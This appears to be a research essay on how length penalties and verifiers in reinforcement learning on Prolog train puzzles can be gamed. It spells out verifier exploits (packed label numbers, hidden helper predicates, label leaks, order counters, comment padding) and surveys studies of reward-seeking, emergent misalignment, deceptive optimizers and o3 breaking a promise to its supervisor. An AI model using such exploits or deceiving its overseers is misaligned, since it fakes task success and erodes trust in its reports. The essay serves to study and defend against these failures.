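The proposed experiment works only if a table's measured length grows with the number of trains. A policy can prevent that growth in several ways. Most follow from how Prolog works or how the designer defines length, and nobody has reported a policy using them on the train puzzles. A policy could also exploit a learned measure of length, as trained models have already done with similar measures.

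### Packing the table into a number

A policy can write the whole table as a single number. In the four-train puzzle, the directions are east, west, west, east. With 1 for east and 0 for west, this is the binary number 1001, or 9 in ordinary notation. The following program gets the labels back out:

```
eastbound(T) :- atom_concat(train, A, T),
    atom_number(A, K), 1 =:= (9 >> K) /\ 1.
```

The first two conditions extract the number K from the train's name. The last one tests whether digit K of 9 in binary, counting from zero on the right, is a 1.

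Suppose the designer counts every predicate name, variable, constant and operator as one symbol. This program has 16 symbols, and it still has 16 with a hundred trains, because the 9 becomes a single constant of about 30 digits. A rule with five conditions on one car has 20 symbols, so the packed table is shorter however many trains there are.

*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) shows that any dataset can be reproduced from a single number. The method writes each value in binary, joins the digits into one string, and reads the string as a fraction between 0 and 1. For the four trains, the fraction is 0.1001 in binary, or 0.5625. Doubling it and dropping the whole part shifts the digits one place to the left, and repeating this gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. These four numbers, starting with 0.5625, correspond to the trains in order. A train is eastbound if its number is at least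 0.5, which is true of the first and the last.

Boué then turns the procedure into a smooth formula with one adjustable parameter, which can draw animals or produce a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". The parameter has to be very precise, because encoding 50 values at 8 bits each takes 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. When he encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index, the formula reproduced them all, but its predictions for later days were random. He concludes that counting parameters is a doubtful measure of complexity and that measures based on compression, such as MDL, may be better.

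Counting the bits in each constant fixes this. If each of the other symbols takes 6 bits, enough for a vocabulary of 64, the packed table takes 90 bits plus one per train, and the five-condition rule takes 120 bits. The rule is therefore shorter when there are more than 30 trains.

The designer has to penalize the bits of the entire program. If the penalty counted only numbers, the policy could store the labels elsewhere, such as in a long piece of text. Counting characters would also leave room for them. Unicode, the standard list of characters, has over a million codes, so one character can hold about 20 bits and five can hold the labels of 100 trains. When the penalty covers every bit, packing can't save much, because no code can describe 100 random labels, half of them east, in fewer than 96 bits on average.

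Packing also affects the 1 − L/T reward, where T is the table's length. With 100 trains, a plain list takes about 650 bits in this code (6 for each "eastbound" and 7 for each train's number), and the packed table takes 190. If the designer sets T to 650, the packed table gets a reward of 0.71 every time. Attempting the 120-bit rule would then earn more on average only if the attempt passed more than 87 percent of the time. To prevent this, the designer has to set T to the length of the shortest table the language allows.

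### Storage outside the measured text

Even an exact bit count is useless if the labels are somewhere the designer doesn't count. A policy could define a helper predicate:

```
eastbound(T) :- good(T).
good(train0).
good(train3).
```

If the designer measures only the clause for "eastbound", this table has four symbols however many trains it lists. Measuring only the longest clause also fails, because a table can consist of many short clauses. Similarly, in an example by Ji and colleagues, Eusolver could replace three short formulas with the constants from −1 to 5. Counting every clause solves both problems.

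A worse case is a solution that reads the labels while it runs:

```
eastbound(T) :- \+ westbound(T).
```

In Prolog, `\+` means that what follows cannot be derived. If the verifier has loaded the westbound labels as facts, this five-symbol program classifies every train correctly. *SLR* describes a validation program that encodes the background facts and both sets of labels. Its formal definition tests an answer against the background facts alone, so this program would work only if an implementation also let answers query the labels.

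Renaming wouldn't expose this solution, because the labels would get the new names too. The solution would therefore pass the isomorphic check as a correct rule. Helff and colleagues describe two kinds of table from their tests. Both name trains or cars, and neither uses the labels.

The fix is to count or remove everything the solution can access. For the train puzzles, the verifier can keep the labels in a separate process and give the solution only the facts about the cars. A solution that can open files or use the internet needs stricter isolation, since it could download a table or ask a language model for the labels. Banning extra tools is simpler. *Know When to Explore* (2025) describes a model that began putting Python code in its solutions while being trained on maths problems. The designers treated this as reward hacking and gave zero reward to any solution containing executable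 code. That ban would be too strict for the train puzzles, because some hidden rules in SLR-Bench need Prolog's tools for counting and arithmetic.

Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in 2026, shows how hard it is to decide what counts toward a model's size. Contestants had to predict unseen text as well as possible with a language model whose weights and training code fit into 16 megabytes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, most of them with help from AI coding agents. The contest's help page, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, allowed contestants to use training data during evaluation only if they included it in the 16 megabytes.

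Contestants still disagreed with the organisers about what was allowed. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio recounts scoring 0.9642 bits per byte with an n-gram cache, which predicts the next piece of text from what followed the same few pieces earlier. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's simple baseline scored 1.22. The organisers banned such caches, including in entries already submitted, on the day he published an article about his result.

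A cache that fills up during evaluation stores information that isn't in the 16 megabytes. This can be legitimate, because in prequential coding the receiver also has all the earlier text. OpenAI accepted an entry that kept training during evaluation because it trained only on passages it had already been scored on. The designer has to decide what information the receiver has before deciding what counts as storage.

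When an entry that broke the guidelines got an unusually good score, other contestants' agents sometimes copied the invalid idea. OpenAI had to build a bot to flag suspicious entries for human review. In reinforcement learning, such ideas spread automatically, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

### Convenient numbering

A rule can also be short because of how someone numbered the trains. Suppose the eastbound trains in a puzzle are train0 to train9 and the westbound ones are train10 to train19. The following program gets them all right:

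```
eastbound(T) :- atom_length(T, 6).
```

The rule classifies a train as eastbound if its name has six characters. It has five symbols, so it is shorter than even the red-car rule, which has eight.

In at least one SLR-Bench puzzle, the eastbound trains seem to have been numbered first. GPT-5 Mini's table of eastbound trains for problem 685 listed exactly train0 to train9. Half the trains in every puzzle go east, so this puzzle had twenty. Random numbering would put all ten eastbound trains first in about one in 185,000 puzzles of that size. GPT-5 Mini wrote ten separate facts, but a length penalty would have rewarded a shorter rule based on the numbering.

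The generator could produce this order because once it has enough trains going one way, it skips any more of them. If the hidden rule makes 99 percent of random trains eastbound, the first ten drawn are all eastbound 90 percent of the time, and the generator then accepts only westbound ones. If it numbers the trains as it accepts them, the eastbound trains are train0 to train9. A rule that makes only 1 percent of trains eastbound would usually put them last. If the rule split trains evenly, the first ten would all go the same way only 0.2 percent of the time.

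Renaming the trains fixes this only if the verifier shuffles both the names and the order of the facts. In their example of the isomorphic check, Helff and colleagues rename train0 to t1 and train1 to t2, which keeps the order. The six-character rule would fail because the new names are shorter. But a policy could still pass by writing a rule that contains no names and uses Prolog to list the trains in the order their facts appear, then accepts the first half.

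Even a full shuffle can leave a small puzzle in a convenient order. With four trains, the rule "the first two go east" still holds after one random shuffle a sixth of the time. The chance that it holds after each of three independent shuffles is one in 216.

The order of the verifier's queries can also reveal the labels:

```
eastbound(_) :- flag(k, N, N+1), N < 10.
```

In SWI-Prolog, a widely used version of the language, `flag` keeps a counter, which here goes up by one each time the verifier queries a train. The program returns yes for the first ten queries and no afterwards. If the verifier always checks the eastbound trains first, the program passes on the original trains, on renamed ones, and on new ones if ten go each way. Querying the trains in random order, or restarting the program for each train, fixes this.

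Unlike the packed table, these solutions are still short under a more careful bit count. On a puzzle whose true rule has five conditions, an accurate length penalty favours them over the rule.

### A language in which the odd rule is short

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

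Suppose a car is "gred" if it is red and belongs to one of the first hundred trains, or is blue and belongs to a later one, and "bled" if the colours are the other way round. If the policy sees only the first hundred trains, "has a gred car" fits exactly as well as "has a red car". Defining "gred" in terms of red and blue takes extra symbols, so the red-car rule looks shorter. But in a language whose basic words are "gred" and "bled", "red" needs the longer definition, since a red car is gred in the first hundred trains and bled afterwards. Which rule is shorter therefore depends on the language, and the examples can't determine which language to use.

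This follows from the definition of description length. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that a change of language would shift the lengths by less than the difference between them. The train puzzles are too small for that assumption.

A policy can exploit the choice of language if it has any influence over it. Designers may want to let the policy invent predicates, because a good one can shorten many rules. But if the penalty doesn't count invented definitions, the policy can add "gred", or a predicate true of exactly the eastbound trains, without being penalized. Designers can prevent this by fixing the language before training and penalizing every definition added to it.

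The length of a definition can be spread over many puzzles. A 100-bit definition that saves 10 bits in each of 1,000 puzzles reduces the total by 9,900 bits, while a definition useful in only one puzzle rarely saves more bits than it adds. Elmoznino and colleagues apply the same reasoning to computer programs, where repeated code should become a function only if that shortens the whole program. But each puzzle should count only once. If training repeats a puzzle 500 times and every repetition counts as a new use, a stored table for that puzzle will easily save more bits than it adds.

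A language fixed before training can still contain predicates that happen to make the wrong answer short. Standard Prolog, for example, includes `atom_length`, which makes the six-character rule above possible. Allowing only the predicates in the prompt would exclude `atom_length`, but it would also exclude hidden rules that need counting. The designer could instead remove individual predicates that read names, but she would have to think of them all.

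### When a model measures the length

A language model can measure an answer's length without a hand-made code by estimating how predictable each token is. But training then favors answers that are predictable to this particular model, which may not be good solutions.

The blog post *Poirot Confronts Goodhart* reports a small experiment of this kind. A model was trained to summarize records of AI agents fixing software. Its reward was higher the more predictable the summary was to a second model, which had fixed weights and was given the original record. Before training, this looked like a good measure because it scored the sound summary above a flawed one in 44 of 48 pairs.

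The run failed within 30 training steps. At step 10, the summaries looked plausible but contained invented error messages. By step 30, the policy was repeating the name of a piece of code from the original. It later produced long strings of digits, and by step 190 it was writing only dashes and quotation marks, which earned one of the highest rewards in the run. A judge model rated faithfulness at 2.1 out of 5 before training and 1 at step 30. Making the KL penalty five times stronger kept the text readable for longer but didn't make it more faithful.

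These summaries had no other test to pass. In the train puzzles, a string of dashes gets no reward because it labels no trains, so the same collapse is unlikely. But a policy could add dashes after a percent sign in a working table, and the answer would still pass because Prolog treats that text as a comment. If a table has 128 tokens at 2 bits each, adding 1,000 dashes at 0.05 bits each lowers the average from 2 bits per token to 0.27, although the total rises from 256 bits to 306. The rewards in the blog post were around −1 for texts of a thousand characters, which suggests that they were averages. A designer should penalize the total number of bits rather than the average.

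The post also reports several attempted repairs. One replaced the reward with a large negative number if the summary was too predictable without the original. Faithfulness reached 4 out of 5 at step 30, but by step 50 the policy had learned to stay just within the limit and the rating was back at 1. Another repair subtracted from the reward how predictable the summary was without the original, so that generic text earned nothing. This prevented nonsense in all four runs, but average faithfulness fell from 3.0 at step 30 to 1.5 at step 70 while the reward kept rising. Most of the other variants had only one run, so their exact ranking means little.

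The subtraction would fail badly on the train puzzles if the scoring model had access to the labels. A table copied from the prompt is very easy to predict with the prompt and hard to predict without it, so it would score very well.

Related rewards have had similar problems. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model for confidence in its own answers. Directly maximizing the confidence score raised accuracy at first, but then the model collapsed. Training was stable when the score was used only to weight responses relative to one another. *Know When to Explore* also found its certainty score easy to exploit, and rescaled it to between 0 and 1 within each group of responses. Relative scoring isn't a complete fix, though, because the blog post's runs collapsed even though they used GRPO, which also compares responses within a group.

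Elmoznino and colleagues provide a milder example, using evolutionary search instead of a trained policy and seeking images whose parts combine into larger patterns. One reward measured how much new structure appears when the parts of an image are modelled together, and it produced images with repeated shapes and a common theme. For comparison, a second reward measured only the total amount of structure, estimated from how much a small neural network had to learn to reproduce the image. The search satisfied this reward by filling images with unrelated bands of different colours. The measure was working as defined, since the bands did contain learnable structure.

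Elmoznino and colleagues' experiments with strings show that the choice of compressor matters. RePair, a standard method of finding repeated patterns, adds a rule whenever a pair of symbols repeats, so it can find many rules even in random strings. Elmoznino and colleagues changed it to add a rule only when the total description becomes shorter. They also found that it could miss a long repeated pattern if pieces of that pattern occurred elsewhere, so they added a second search to catch these patterns. They leave open how much the scores would change with another compressor. A designer who uses a compressor in a reward could check for such changes by scoring the final answers with a different one.

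### Comparing the checks

The table below compares five solutions to a puzzle with 100 trains. The puzzle's true rule has five conditions on one car. The eastbound trains are train0 to train49, so that the order rule works. The bit counts use the same code as before, with 6 bits for an ordinary symbol, 7 for a train's number and 100 for the packed labels.

| Solution | Symbols | Bits | Shuffled renaming | Fresh cases |
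|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 100 | 650 | fails | fails |
| Packed table | 16 | 190 | fails | fails |
| "Number below 50" | 12 | 73 | fails | fails |
| Leaked label | 5 | 30 | passes | fails if the new labels are out of reach |
| True rule | 20 | 120 | passes | passes |

The true rule is the fourth shortest of five when length is counted in symbols. When length is counted in bits, it is shorter than the packed table but still longer than the order rule and the leaked label. Shuffled renaming detects the order rule, and isolating the labels prevents the leak.

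A test needs only a few new trains to catch a table. One going each way is enough to fail the plain table, because it labels both westbound. A policy could add a guess to its table, such as that trains with a green car also go east. If the guess gets each new train right half the time, the table has a 1.6 percent chance of passing six new trains. GPT-5 Nano found a correct rule for 3 percent of the hard puzzles. Even at that rate, attempting the rule would earn more reward on average than writing a table, without any length penalty.

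A length penalty is more useful when new labels are scarce. With only two new trains, a table with a guess passes 25 percent of the time, while an attempt at the rule passes 3 percent of the time. Suppose the designer multiplies the reward for passing by 1 − L/T, where L is the length in bits and T is 190, the length of the packed table. The packed table then gets no reward even when its guess is right, while the attempt at the rule gets about 0.01 on average.

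A length penalty can also remove redundant facts that fresh cases don't detect. Suppose the policy writes the true rule and adds three facts about named eastbound trains that the rule already covers. The facts don't change the labels of new trains, so the answer passes every fresh case. The answer also passes under shuffled renaming, because the rule still gives every label correctly. At 13 bits each, the three facts add 39 bits, so the rule alone gets a higher reward for any positive λ.

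## Short solutions that generalize but are not the intended ones

A penalty on the description length of the whole policy would favour a policy that answers SLR-Bench puzzles by listing the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule, as long as the verifier accepts the lists. The instruction "copy the eastbound labels from the prompt" works on every puzzle, and the policy has to store it only once. A procedure for finding rules also has to be stored only once, but it is much longer. A penalty on the length of each answer would count against the lists, because they are long.

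The isomorphic check rules out the lists, but the problem is more general. Across many tasks, a penalty on the policy favours the shortest strategy that earns the reward on all of them, which may be a general way of satisfying the verifier rather than the skill the designer intended. Khalifa and colleagues' small models are a partial example. They learned to tamper with the files that checked their arithmetic, then hard-coded the tests in unrelated programming problems.

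Some invented numbers illustrate what determines the outcome. Each policy below has a part it stores once and a part it needs for each task.

| Policy | Stored once (bits) | Per task (bits) | Total for 10 tasks | Total for 100 | Total for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rule for each task | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| A general way to satisfy the verifier | 5,000 | 20 | 5,200 | 7,000 | 25,000 |
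| A general form of the intended skill | 8,000 | 10 | 8,100 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

With 10 tasks, separate rules are shortest. From 28 tasks on, satisfying the verifier is shorter than separate rules, and above 300 the intended skill is shortest. This last result depends entirely on the 10 and the 20. Swapping them would make satisfying the verifier shorter than the intended skill for any number of tasks. In both cases, more variety gets rid of separate rules but doesn't determine which general strategy replaces them.

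### Seeking reward and hacking it

A policy can satisfy a verifier without having any idea that there is one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates two things that people often confuse. Reward hacking concerns only what a model does, while reward-seeking means that it reasons about what would earn reward and acts on the answer. A model that could hard-code a test, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. (A grader is whatever scores the output, so a verifier is one kind.)

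The lookup tables in the train puzzles are reward hacking. They may or may not come from reward-seeking, because a policy could also write them out of habit, and we can't tell which by counting them.

Reward-seeking is one candidate for the compact strategy in the table because a single aim, "find out what is graded and do that", could replace a separate description of what people want in each task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that all do as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

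### Why varied training might favour it

*Physics of RL* (2026) describes a toy model of when reward-seeking should spread. It sorts a policy's responses to a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. The expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of responses that seek reward, s is how well those responses do, and l is how well the others do. The post calls l the "local skill", since it consists of habits that work on one task and may be useless on the next. In the extreme case, the local skill is a lookup table of good actions for every training task.

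Training raises p when s is larger than l, and it improves both skills in proportion to how often the policy uses each. On a single task with a small p, the local skill gets nearly all the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. If there are many tasks, and the tendency to seek reward carries over between them while local skills don't, every task strengthens the same tendency. Above some number of tasks, which the post calls the critical diversity, reward-seeking comes to dominate.

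The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A simplified calculation gives such a line. Training learns that reward-seeking pays only from responses that try it, which makes the push towards it proportional to p. The same push also moves a rare behaviour less than a common one, which adds another factor of p. With n identical tasks, p then grows at a rate of about n × (s − l) × p². It takes off only if

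n × G > 1/p₀

where p₀ is the starting share and G is the gap s − l, added up over the training time before the local skill catches up. If one task is just enough for a strategy that starts in one response out of ten, it takes a hundred tasks for a strategy that starts in one out of a thousand.

*Physics of RL* finds the same qualitative pattern in simulations where the tasks differ. It acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, for example that getting better at the task itself does not help the reward-seeking responses, so its results are not a forecast.

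The toy model also has no term for description length. One reader asks for a penalty in the comments and gives two opposing intuitions about its effect. If reward-seeking generalizes very well and local skills don't, a penalty should make the policy converge on reward-seeking, however rare it was at first, because one skill is penalized less than many. But if reward-seeking sits on top of the local skill in each task, it adds to the penalty, and the policy would do better to use that capacity for the local skill.

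The train puzzles show when each intuition holds. If only a correct rule can pass the check, a policy that thinks about the verifier still has to find the rule, so it needs extra bits on top of the full rule-finding skill. A compression penalty on the policy would remove those extra bits. Under the extensional check, a policy that thinks about the verifier can pass without the rule-finding skill, so the penalty favours it. Compression is dangerous here mainly when the verifier accepts something easier than the task.

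Even if every verifier is sound, a compression penalty might favor an unintended solution by shortening the description of the policy's aims rather than its skills. A policy trained on medicine, law and programming has to represent what a good answer is in each field, and "whatever gets graded well" might be shorter than a separate standard for each.

### Traits that travel with the reward

A strategy can spread without the reward mentioning it, and there is an exact formula for how fast. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define a trait as any measurable property of a prompt and its response. For a trait that depends only on the text, they derive

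change in the average trait = Cov(ω, trait)

where ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the responses that gain probability tend to have more of the trait. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation. As an example, suppose a tenth of responses reason about the grader, and one step multiplies their probability by 1.09 and that of the others by 0.99. The share rises from 10 to 10.9 percent.

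In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues gave some responses a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with suggested answers, some of which were wrong. The reward depended only on correctness. The formula closely tracked the change in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions during training.

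A length penalty enters this formula through ω and selects for whatever tends to accompany short responses, intended or not. It could even select against reward-seeking, because reasoning about a grader takes words. *Physics of RL* sets aside penalties on the length of reasoning for this reason. But a policy might keep tracking the grader without writing about it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training favours reward-seeking.

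### What o3 did when its beliefs changed

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a policy that optimizes for its grade and one that optimizes for doing the task behave alike whenever the grader rewards the task. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents in which these two preferences were swapped.

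In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by using that tool. It broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents. So the test with the documents mostly shows that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. In an example from the shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

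Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in which the grader conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model's preference for the grader grew during the run, while its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of their four main tests and mixed on the other two.

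They then applied the method to two models that had learned to edit test files when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks with unit tests. On one matter of style, the reward-hacking version of GPT-OSS-120B shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the reward-hacking version shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the training had taught the models something broader than that.

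The o3 result comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and found no such effect. This fits Helff and colleagues' counts of lookup tables, which also differed between OpenAI's models and others trained with RLVR.

None of these experiments measured how compact reward-seeking is. They support the claim that reward-seeking can grow during training, but it would also grow if it earned more reward, even if it were not compact.

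### Easier to misbehave everywhere

A different kind of training, imitation, provides more direct evidence on compactness. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The result is surprising because learning to write insecure code would have been enough to fit the examples.

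In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice tends to become harmful in general. To get a model that was harmful only about medicine, they had to add a KL penalty that kept its behaviour on other subjects close to the original model's. They could then compare the two models.

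The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the weights. It was also more stable, as it held up better when the learned change was disturbed. It had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text like that used in pretraining, which may explain why such a direction was already available.

The size of a change to the weights differs from its description length, but the intuition is the same, and Varma and colleagues' account of grokking uses a similar notion of efficiency. The narrow version needs both the harmful tendency and a condition that confines it to medicine. Including the condition would increase a penalty on the change in the weights, so the penalty would favour leaving it out.

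This is about the worst case for a designer, because the general solution is simpler than the narrow one and fits the data at least as well. However, because the training data consisted of harmful answers, the experiment is evidence that models prefer general solutions but doesn't show that they prefer bad ones.

### Short programs that plan

People worried about compact strategies before there was much experimental evidence about them. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that a preference for simple policies favours policies that are themselves optimizers, meaning they search through possible actions for ones that serve some goal. Such a policy is a kind of compression because it stores a goal and a search method instead of a good action for every situation.

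Their informal model resembles the table of bits at the start. Training has a budget of N units of optimization to spend on a policy that must work in B kinds of environment. It can build in a general planner of strength p, which takes f(p) units, and it divides the rest among the environments. Each environment then benefits by

p + (N − f(p)) / B

The planner helps in every kind of environment, while the rest of the budget is split among more habits as the number of kinds, B, grows. Suppose the budget N is 100 units and a planner of strength p uses p² of them. When B is 2, the best p is 1, and the other 99 units go to separate habits. When B is 10, the best p is 5. When B is 20 or more, the best p is 10, and the planner uses the whole budget.

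We can't infer the planner's goal from this. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that many goals lead to good behaviour in training. A planner that understood its situation might perform well only to avoid being changed, then pursue a different goal later.

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain hostile reasoning of this sort. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations that each run only once, so its size is the number of steps in the computation. Christiano gave an informal argument that it could not. A hostile reasoner has to work out that it should behave well for now, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just behave well.

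Hubinger's 2019 reply, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, sketches a proof that, under certain assumptions, the smallest circuit for some tasks is deceptive. The argument shows only that such tasks exist, and they might be very rare. But it does mean that choosing the smallest circuit can't by itself guarantee avoiding deception.

A description-length penalty is also weaker than the limit on circuit size that Christiano considers. A short program can run for a very long time, and the penalty doesn't count the steps of any deliberation it does. For example, a program that searches through all possible plans might be only three lines long, but it would be an enormous circuit.

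### A model of the judge

The clearest case in which the wrong general solution is shorter comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

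People train the reporter on cases in which they know the answer. It could learn to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond into plain language, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera feed would conclude. The two reporters give the same answers throughout training. They differ when a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, because the person would say the diamond is safe.

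A model of the person has roughly a fixed length, but the translation may get longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated and its internal concepts resemble human ones less. With a strong enough predictor, a compression penalty would favor the reporter that tells people what they would have believed anyway. More training cases of the same sort don't help, because both reporters pass them all. The Occam bound also applies to both reporters, but only for new questions from the same source, which in this example are questions that people can judge for themselves.

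Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could tell a plausible story of how it would fail. Such a story need not describe real systems. If a predictor trained on human text already represents diamonds, theft and photographs much as people do, the honest translation could be quite short, perhaps shorter than a model of human error.

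### When the general answer is the intended one

A similar reply applies to reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has strong reasons to represent its user and developer as well as its grader. If so, "what the user wants" may take about as many bits to specify as "what the grader rewards", and a length penalty would hardly distinguish between them.

The reward can still separate the reward-seeking policy from the intended one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* attributes the outcome of training to two influences, the reward and a prior that makes some patterns of thought more likely from the start. A penalty on the policy changes the prior. Where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, the reward favours the reward-seeking policy, and no reasonable preference for short policies will offset that.

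Generalization can also be useful. Arithmetic applies to many tasks, as another comment on *Physics of RL* points out, and there is nothing wrong with a policy learning it. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The trained GPT-OSS-20B improved on subjects that weren't in the training and on separate alignment tests, although other models improved much less. This suggests that honesty can generalize beyond the training subjects, as harmful behavior does when it spreads from medical advice to other subjects.

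If the reward is right, preferring a general solution does no harm on the tasks the reward covers, because a pure reward-seeker would do what people want there. It might behave differently where nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more training tasks may not expose it, because a seeker that correctly predicts its graders earns full reward on those too.

Inoculation prompting is one remedy that doesn't act on the length of the policy. Developers write a training prompt that permits the unwanted behaviour, so a model that cheats is following instructions and has less reason to learn to disregard them in general. Redwood Research suggests that this can help aligned motivations do nearly as well in training as reward-seeking. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that it might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to particular settings, and that researchers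 can't yet predict which will happen.

Varying the verifiers along with the tasks would help against shortcuts that exploit flaws in the verifiers. The policy can store a single exploit for a flaw that all the verifiers share, but it needs more bits per task if each verifier has different weaknesses. In the invented example, raising the exploit's size from 20 bits per task to 40 would make the intended skill the shortest strategy from about 100 tasks instead of 300.
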